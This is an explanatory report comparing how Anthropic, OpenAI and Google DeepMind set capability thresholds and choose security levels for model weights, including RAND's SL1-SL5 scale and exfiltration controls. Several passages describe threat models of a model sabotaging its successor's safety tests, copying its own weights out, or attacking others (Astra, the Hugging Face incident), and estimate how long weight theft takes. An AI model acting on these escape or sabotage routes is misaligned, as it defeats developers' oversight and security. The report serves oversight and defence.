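Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the current model and the danger level and for new tests every three months. The buffer was measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic later dropped both rules because it concluded that the science of testing could not support a precise buffer and that the three-month cycle made its teams favour frequent tests over good ones. In October 2024 it switched to requiring new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Under the current policy, Anthropic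 publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which should flag that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Staff then investigate how close the model is. If they decide it is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, they may reset the alert. Resetting is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets a company respond to a warning by moving the alert threshold.

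### Who makes the decision

All three companies use test results to make the decision, but the results alone do not settle it. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, so the decision can depend on who makes it.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. The Substack article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the new governance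 section thin and criticised the limited external accountability.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell who does the underlying work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How the current thresholds compare

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, effective 8 July 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, dated 17 April 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI published a separate document for legal requirements in May 2026, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. In August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework, and in September it was still applying the 2025 definitions.

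| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, lower threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | "Tracked": helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
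| Biological weapons, higher threshold | Lets a well-resourced team develop and use a novel weapon without one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the making of a regulated or novel one without human help | "Critical": helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
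| Cyberattack, lower threshold | None | "High": automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | None |
| Cyberattack, higher threshold | None | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal | "Critical": helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
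| Automated AI research, lower threshold | None | "High": is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "Acceleration": has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Automated AI research, higher threshold | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | "Critical": is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Automation": can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost |

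Thresholds in the same row are not equivalent. For example, Google DeepMind's "Critical" level for biological weapons concerns attackers with modest resources, so it is closer to the other companies' lower thresholds than to their higher ones.

OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds are the easiest to check, because they describe actions an observer could watch a model perform. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave some room for argument, but much less than Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm at severe scale". An assessor applying that phrase has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

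Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so the hacking ability of the company's Mythos system does not cross one by itself. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most and that it deals with other dangers elsewhere. Anyone judging how Anthropic handles hacking ability has to look at its system cards and Risk Reports instead.

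The three companies also disagree about how much faster AI research has to become before it is dangerous. Anthropic's figure is a doubling, OpenAI's highest threshold is a fivefold speed-up, and Google DeepMind gives no number. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold also applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so the company would confirm that a model had reached it after the acceleration had begun.

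### What doubling the rate of progress means

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could fully replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the normal rate.

Suppose that in a normal year developers train with 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power 3 times as useful. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. If the rate of progress doubles, two normal years of progress happen in one year, and effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

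An 18-fold increase in one year, double the normal 9-fold, falls far short of the threshold. In the example, it represents only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

The example also shows how hard the threshold is to reach. AI researchers can write better algorithms quickly, but chips and power stations take longer to build. If computing power still grew only threefold in the year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81 (3 × 27), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). OpenAI does not measure its own threshold in effective compute, but on the same assumptions, its fivefold speed-up would mean that effective compute grew about 59,000-fold in a year.

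Anthropic also warns against confusing progress with productivity. AI tools that double each researcher's output do not necessarily double the rate of progress, since researchers may still have to wait for computing power or experimental results. A report that a company's engineers are twice as productive is therefore not evidence that the company has crossed the threshold.

The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are hard to establish. Anthropic has to estimate progress in overall AI capabilities, which has no agreed unit. It offers effective compute only as an illustration. It also has to know how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, and the last period that allows a clean comparison gets further away every year.

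### Why Anthropic changed the threshold again in July 2026

Anthropic has clarified or revised this threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The February text referred to compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress.

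The July revision dealt with the harder question of whether a model has crossed the threshold if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that the easy discoveries run out, so that human researchers alone would achieve only a threefold gain in a year, but with AI systems the gain stays at the usual ninefold. People alone would need two years to achieve a ninefold gain, so the AI systems have doubled the rate of progress compared with what people would have managed without them, even though progress is no faster than before.

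Anthropic decided that it has not. Under the July wording, progress must be double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. In the example, the gain would have to reach 81. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

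The threshold's stated purpose is to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress will probably continue at the same speed. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This reasoning is sound for a threshold about runaway acceleration, but a company could hand most of its research to AI systems without crossing that threshold, as long as progress stayed steady and the systems could not replace the whole staff. Another of Anthropic's thresholds partly covers this case. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, and Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies.

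### Decisions about particular models

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which at the time was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched its previous model, Opus 4.5.

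Anthropic therefore did part of what crossing the threshold would have required, while maintaining that the model had not crossed it. This was more cautious than relying on that finding alone. It also shows that the finding was a judgement that informed people could have disagreed about.

The decisions on biological weapons later in the year concerned two thresholds, a lower one for weapons that are not novel and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, records that the company treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more recent Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published that month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the finding but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

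The two decisions do not conflict, because helping a science graduate make a known weapon is a much lower threshold than replacing a world-leading specialist in the design of a new one. A headline saying that a model "did not cross Anthropic's biology threshold" is ambiguous unless it specifies which threshold.

OpenAI's decision on Astra is the clearest case of a company finding that its own model had crossed a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack. It tightened security immediately, without waiting for proof, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold.

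OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra did far better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and it took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

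The published evidence covers only a few systems, while the first part of OpenAI's definition refers to "many". OpenAI seems to have taken the cautious view. It was also in a better position to judge than Anthropic had been with Opus 4.6, because a working attack is direct evidence that a model has an ability. Failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since better testers might have succeeded.

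### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The main objection to this process is that the company writes the threshold, decides whether its model has reached it, and can change the wording at any time. The company also loses money if its decision delays a release.

Critics can point to several thresholds that Anthropic has changed or dropped. Its 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards if an AI system could copy itself and survive on its own. In 2024 it made this ability a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic later struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for automating entry-level research. Two weeks after announcing this, it replaced the whole policy, and version 3.4 contains no such threshold. It also revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, six months before finding that Mythos 5.2 had not reached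 it.

None of this proves that Anthropic acted in bad faith. It published its reasons for each change, and its sabotage threshold addresses much of the same danger as the entry-level threshold did. But a company that repeatedly finds its models close to a threshold and then changes it cannot expect outsiders to take its word that the old threshold was badly set.

Other companies have also narrowed what they track. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, arguing that it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the removal of risk areas and warned that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete.

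Companies reply that fixed tests go out of date. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024 when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that tests chosen beforehand could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It promised instead to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the threshold. The Astra results support the claim that fixed tests go out of date. A benchmark on which a model scores 100% can no longer measure improvement, and OpenAI needed fresh problems to get a trustworthy result.

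But this reply justifies changing the tests, not the threshold. A company can commit to a stable description of the danger and still measure it with whatever methods work best. For Astra, OpenAI replaced its tests but kept the definition it had published 16 months earlier, and then found that the model met it.

Sometimes the description does need to change, as with the ambiguity that Anthropic's readers found. The company could then report its next results under both the old wording and the new. If the model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the public would know that the rewording had changed the outcome.

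Outside judges would answer the objection more fully, and they would help most on self-improvement, where they are currently missing. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, noted that outside organisations had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. The essay calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. These bodies would need extensive access to internal company information, because it includes much of the evidence on automated research. Google DeepMind, for instance, may use data on its own research progress to judge whether it is near these thresholds.

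Another problem with Anthropic's policy is that it guarantees an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic itself finds that a model has not crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to let an outsider check that finding unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. Anthropic agrees with its critics about the long-term solution, and its policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

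## Choosing how strong the security must be

When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must decide how much stronger its security needs to be. That depends on who might steal the model, what they could do with it and how hard they would try. Several companies describe the security they need using the SL1 to SL5 scale, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024, or similar terms.

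### From a dangerous ability to a level of protection

The company first asks who could use a stolen copy of the model to do serious damage that they could not do already. It then asks which attackers could get the weights to those people, and chooses security that should stop those attackers.

Anthropic explained this reasoning in unusual detail in its May 2025 policy. Its lower weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. At that threshold, the ASL-3 security standard had to protect the model's weights from activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It did not have to stop state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups with state-level resources. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little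 from a model that can help people with basic training, and Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would not make the attackers excluded from the standard much more dangerous.

The higher weapons threshold concerned models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. States would have a reason to steal such a model for that purpose, so Anthropic expected to need a higher security standard, ASL-4, which was meant to stop theft by states.

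This method can fail if someone steals the model for a different purpose. A state might steal it for its commercial value and then let copies spread, and novices could get the weapons help from those copies. A company therefore has to consider every reason someone might steal a model, including reasons unrelated to the threshold the model has crossed.

Companies also rarely specify how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It finds all twelve weak on this point, often because the companies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. This leaves outsiders little basis for judging whether the promised security is strong enough, even though they can check whether a company installed it.

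### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its report on securing model weights, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and used the experts' estimates to score how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level (SL) at which attackers could plausibly use the method that the measure blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes, so a company needs defences against them only at SL4 or SL5.

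| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target | No number given |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | No number given |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | World-famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
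| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Operations that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that matter most to those states | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as security that can "likely" stop the attackers each level is meant to stop. It is less confident about SL5, which it defines as security that someone "could plausibly" claim would stop most of the attackers at that level.

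SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 may be well defended against outsiders even though many of its own engineers could steal the model.

A security level describes the whole system, so strength in one place does not make up for a gap in another. If a company keeps its weights in a well-guarded data centre but a researcher has left a copy on an ordinary server, a thief will take the copy. An assessor should therefore start by looking for the easiest route to the weights.

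RAND did not intend its lists of measures as a standard that companies could be certified against. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that says it meets SL4 could mean that it has installed RAND's SL4 measures or that it has evidence it can stop SL4 attackers.

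The scale also covers only the theft of weights, not tampering, in which an attacker alters a model without taking it. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* added a parallel set of five levels for the techniques behind the models. These techniques are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

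### When theft is the danger and when it is not

If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a thief who posts its weights online would let novices get that help without the company's safeguards. Protection against theft therefore matters a great deal. But a user might also get around the safeguards without stealing the weights, by finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of questions.

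If a model that helps train its successor has acquired a goal its developers did not intend, it could plant a flaw in the successor or distort the successor's safety tests. Even perfect protection against theft would not prevent this, because no weights are stolen. Anthropic's current policy gives no RAND level for its sabotage threshold. It recommends limiting what models can reach, reviewing their code and monitoring what they do.

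Rival states would badly want to steal a model that can automate AI research, and the model could sabotage the work its developer relies on it to do. Employees become a danger too, because one person with full access to the model could direct the equivalent of a large research staff. For this capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict even their most privileged engineers and their chief executive.

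A model might also copy its own weights to a computer outside the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of insider threat and notes that many defences against state hackers would also work against it. The draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for such a model.

OpenAI faced a related problem in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. It responded partly by monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training and testing. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also isolated its research systems more strictly and further restricted their network access. These measures are meant to stop a model from escaping and attacking others.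 A RAND level barely measures how well they work, so a company could reach SL3 and still be unable to contain its own model.

### Which level each company has chosen

The table matches the companies' thresholds to security levels. A "commitment" is something the company says it will do, a "goal" is something it is working towards, and a "recommendation" is what it thinks developers ought to do. The entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia come from the 2025 policies that METR compared. Meta, xAI and Microsoft have since revised theirs, so anyone judging those companies will need the current text.

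| Company | Threshold | Security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Tracked" levels | Measures in proportion to the risk; no RAND level | Commitment to a process |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical" levels for misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattack | "Security Level 2+": SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, "Acceleration" | About SL3, set before version 3.1 | Recommendation |
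| Google DeepMind | AI research, "Automation" | About SL4, set before version 3.1 | Recommendation, addressed to the whole field |
| OpenAI | "High" for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack or self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" standard; no RAND level | Commitment |
| OpenAI | "Critical" in the same areas | Safeguards during development as well as at release; no security standard defined in the 2025 framework | Commitment, with the level left open |
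| Anthropic | Known biological and chemical weapons | At least its existing ASL-3 protections | Commitment |
| Anthropic | Novel biological and chemical weapons | At least ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use | Commitment |
| Anthropic | Novel biological and chemical weapons | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers; no level | Goal |
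| Anthropic | Automated research | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| Meta | "High" and "Critical" risk | Access for a small group and protection against hacking; no RAND level | Commitment, at "Critical" only as far as is technically and commercially practical |
| xAI | None specified | Enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker, roughly SL3 without insiders | Statement of current practice |
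| Microsoft | "High" risk | Enough to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders, close to SL3 | Commitment |
| Microsoft | "Critical" risk | Its strongest security, with details still to be worked out | Commitment, with the level left open |
| Amazon | Any critical capability threshold | Protection against unauthorised access to weights; no level | Commitment |
| Nvidia | No capability thresholds | Weights restricted to essential staff at first; no level | Commitment |

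None of these companies has firmly committed to SL4. The level appears only in recommendations, and Anthropic expressly declines to promise that it will follow its own recommendations. If an Anthropic model crossed the threshold for novel weapons, the company could keep the security part of its promise by maintaining its ASL-3 protections and extending them to more kinds of use, but this would fall well short of what it thinks developers should do.

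It is less clear whether Google DeepMind has committed to its levels. The company words them as recommendations, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new level for misuse as a commitment. Until Google DeepMind clarifies this, an assessor who finds its security below SL2+ could say the company had missed its own standard, but would have trouble proving it had broken a promise.

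"Security Level 2+" is also a strange level to choose. It extends SL2 to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, who define RAND's SL3. The name leaves unclear whether Google DeepMind thinks it can stop these attackers with fewer measures than RAND's experts considered necessary, or intends to make stealing harder for them without claiming to stop them.

OpenAI's standard is even harder to compare because it is not tied to a class of attacker on a public scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, called the "High" standard vague and noted that OpenAI had not specified its responses to the "Critical" thresholds. This omission was minor in April 2025, when no model was near those thresholds, but became serious in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached one.

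Anthropic's recommendation for automated research has a different problem, which is that the suggested security level may be too low for its stated aim. The aim is that even users backed by the most powerful states should not become much more dangerous by stealing the model, and Anthropic suggests this would probably take security roughly at SL4. But RAND defines SL4 by the *standard* operations of such states, and a model that could automate AI research would justify a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues name a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary reason for building SL5.

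Anthropic says that the right level depends on the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the major powers agreed not to steal from one another, but they have no such agreement now. Anthropic was more cautious in its May 2025 policy, where it called ASL-4 security the minimum for a dramatic acceleration of AI research and expected that it might need something stronger.

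### How Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed which attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier standard had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

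In a footnote, Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. An engineer who can request temporary access therefore counts as sophisticated even if they have no skill at theft, and ASL-3 does not have to stop them. It does have to stop basic insiders, who would include an office manager without such access who is also an expert hacker.

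Anthropic gave a reason for the change at each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it said the danger came from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access to a model, which it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It said the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. For the automation of entry-level AI research, it said the danger came mainly from sabotage inside the company, which requires no theft. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

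Critics objected to both the change and its timing. They pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could request access, and that those employees might be a large share of the technical staff. They also doubted that the company could stop organised criminals without stopping insiders, since hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. RAND likewise says that measures against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as them.

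This second criticism is only partly right. A criminal who takes over an engineer's account is an outside attacker, and ASL-3 still has to stop criminals. But measures that would stop the criminal, such as requiring a second person's approval, would often stop the engineer too. Either Anthropic had those measures and needed the new exclusion less than it might seem, or it lacked them and its protection against organised crime was also in doubt.

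The timing led critics to suspect that Anthropic's security met the new wording but not the old, and that the company had lowered the standard because it would soon have to meet it. They conceded that Anthropic might have had an innocent reason, such as having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. The public evidence does not settle the question. Anthropic presented the activation as a precaution, since it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and it published the change and its reasons.

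Those reasons make a fair case that insiders add little to the danger of novices building weapons. They are weaker for automated research, because a thief could use a stolen model to speed up a less careful developer's work. They also don't explain why the change came that week. A company that wants outsiders to believe such a change is about risk should make it well before it needs the standard, or apply the old wording to the model it is about to release. The name "ASL-3" stayed the same while its meaning changed, so a claim that a model has ASL-3 security needs to specify the version of the policy.

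### Is SL5 possible?

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not think anyone could use existing products and normal industry practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. At SL5, a company would keep its weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Some of the hardware for protecting those copies had yet to be developed. Anthropic later cited RAND's judgement when it rewrote its policy.

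Work on the problem has progressed, but nobody has solved it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from frontier companies, former officials and data centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published the task force's first draft standard in March 2026. They describe the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

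The draft shows how far current practice has to change:

- **Networks.** Everything used to develop and run the protected models internally sits on a network with no outside connection. The weights are in smaller enclaves within it, each in a single building, and any large transfer between enclaves has to travel on encrypted physical media. Training one model across several sites may become impractical.
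- **Chips.** The chips that run the models need to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or gets hold of the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully do this, and new security features take years to design.
- **Training data.** Outside data can carry hidden attacks on a model, and the best current ways of detecting them are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.
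- **People.** The draft proposes five levels of vetting as the closest a private company can get to government security clearances, but leaves open whether that is enough.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, argues that SL5 requires powers that only a government has. It lists isolated facilities at secure locations, other forms of physical isolation, and counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. It also argues that companies lack the commercial incentive to pay for protection this strong.

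The argument that companies need government help is stronger for vetting staff than for securing buildings. Under the draft standard, companies would build to the specifications that the US government uses for rooms holding its most sensitive secrets, and their own security chiefs would certify the result. That would be expensive, but a company that can afford to train frontier models may be able to afford it. But a company cannot check applicants against intelligence files or find out on its own that a foreign agency is trying to recruit one of its engineers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies might need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws to fill this gap.

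In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo led RAND's 2024 report and judged SL5 to be out of reach at the time, but the proposal does not imply that Nevo thought it permanently unattainable.

The schedule is tight even if the effort succeeds. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, when SL5 might first become available. A company that waits for a model to cross the threshold before ordering chips or designing buildings will be years late. RAND advises companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on anything that takes years.

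### What publishing the weights does to security

All of these levels make sense only if the company wants to keep the weights secret. RAND notes that once a company publishes its weights, securing particular copies no longer has any value. An attacker can download the same file even if the company stores its own copy at SL5.

Security can't protect weights that a company has released, so the company has to address the risk of misuse when it decides whether to release them. Under Anthropic's ASL-3 policy, for example, a model had to withstand determined attempts at misuse. Anthropic warned that this might be difficult or impossible once outsiders had the weights and could retrain the model.

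A company that publishes a model's weights also cannot withdraw them if someone finds a year later that better tools let the model do something dangerous. It therefore needs a wider margin between the model's measured abilities and the threshold than a company that keeps the weights private.

Security matters even when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The developer may find in its final tests that it should not release them, but withholding them won't keep them private if they have already leaked. By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model whose weights had leaked irreversibly, and possibly a second.

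One company's release can also change how much security another company's model needs. If a published model can already give novices as much help with weapons as an unreleased one, stealing the unreleased model adds little to that danger. Companies can make this argument honestly, but it gives each of them a reason to relax its security whenever a competitor does. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. The argument also applies only to the abilities that the published model shares, so a company that relaxes its security because novices can get weapons advice elsewhere may still have the world's best hacking model to protect.

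## Putting the security controls in place

Once a company has decided which attackers it must stop, it works out how they could reach the model weights and places controls along each route. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls the company had built by the time it released Claude Opus 4.

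That report considers six parts of an attack. Attackers can get in through an employee's laptop or phone, software and services the company depends on, an office, or the company's machines in the cloud. Once inside, they have to turn limited access into access to the weights, and then get the weights out. Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls against these attacks, but described only some of them.

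### Keeping attackers off employees' computers

An attacker may tamper with a laptop before it reaches the employee, such as by adding a chip that records passwords. Anthropic planned to buy computers directly from vetted manufacturers and to keep a list of approved accessories. This gives researchers less choice and can delay replacements. Under the plan, a device that misses critical updates loses access until someone installs them.

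Company computers also run only approved programs, a control called binary allowlisting. An allowlist blocks every program that nobody has approved, including new malware that ordinary antivirus software might not recognise. It fails if an attacker hides malicious code inside an approved program, so Anthropic also planned to scan outside software packages before anyone downloads them. Even with detection software added, Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting blocks "less sophisticated malware". Researchers probably notice the control more than most staff, since they often want to try new tools and have to wait for approval.

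Attackers may also try to make unauthorized changes to the company's code. For the code repositories that contain weights or security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and a cryptographic signature on each one. The company said this did not slow its engineers much. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves time but means Claude helps protect its own weights. An assessor should ask which changes can be accepted without a person reading them.

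### Compartments and approval by several people

An attacker who controls one employee's account should not be able to reach everything. Companies therefore give each person only the access their job requires, a principle called least privilege, and divide sensitive material into compartments. Anthropic planned several clearance levels, along with research tools that let people work on a model without accessing its weights. But researchers then see less of one another's work, so they may repeat an experiment or miss an error that a colleague in another compartment would have caught.

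OpenAI follows the same principle. Its AccessManager system gives researchers temporary access limited to what they need, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. But in August 2026, after its models' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was still working to reduce "standing privileges", meaning access that people or programs hold permanently. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists this among several changes to OpenAI's research systems.

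An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic had proposed this kind of two-party control for the whole industry in 2023, in *Frontier Model Security*. According to Maginative, OpenAI also requires approval from several people for access to unreleased weights.

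Two-party control can stop a thief who has stolen one account, or a dishonest employee acting alone. It doesn't stop two people working together, and it does little if colleagues approve every request out of habit. Researchers also have to wait for an approver, and the wait is most frustrating when something breaks at night.

Encryption adds another barrier, since a thief who copies encrypted files also needs the key. OpenAI included encryption among the extra controls it placed on its Astra model in August 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encrypting stored files does not protect the weights from someone who can read that computer's memory.

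### Limiting the data that can leave

An attacker who reaches the weights still has to get them out. Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data more specific to model weights than its other controls. Because the files are so large, slowing the flow of data makes the theft take a long time and gives defenders more chances to notice it.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and the company stores each in two bytes. The files then take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief would need about 44 hours to copy them at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

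Storing the weights in fewer bits shortens both times. A thief can do this by rounding each weight before sending the files, though the copied model may perform somewhat worse.

| Bits per weight | Size of files | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |

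The limit has to cover all outgoing connections together. If a company allows 1 megabit a second for each of 100 machines, a thief who controls all of them can copy the 2 terabytes in 44 hours.

The limit also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Suppose the machines send customers 250,000 words a second, at six bytes a word, which is 12 megabits a second. If the company allows twice that for busy periods, a thief could use the spare 12 megabits a second and finish in about 15 days.

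According to OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, the company's research systems block outgoing traffic by default and allow only approved connections. A thief who takes over an approved destination gets past this control but would still face a limit on how much data can leave, so a company has good reason to use both controls.

Researchers who move large datasets or copies of models between sites have to wait or ask for an exemption. The company also needs a fast channel for sending complete sets of model weights to the data centres that serve customers. Assessors should start with that channel because an attacker would look for it first.

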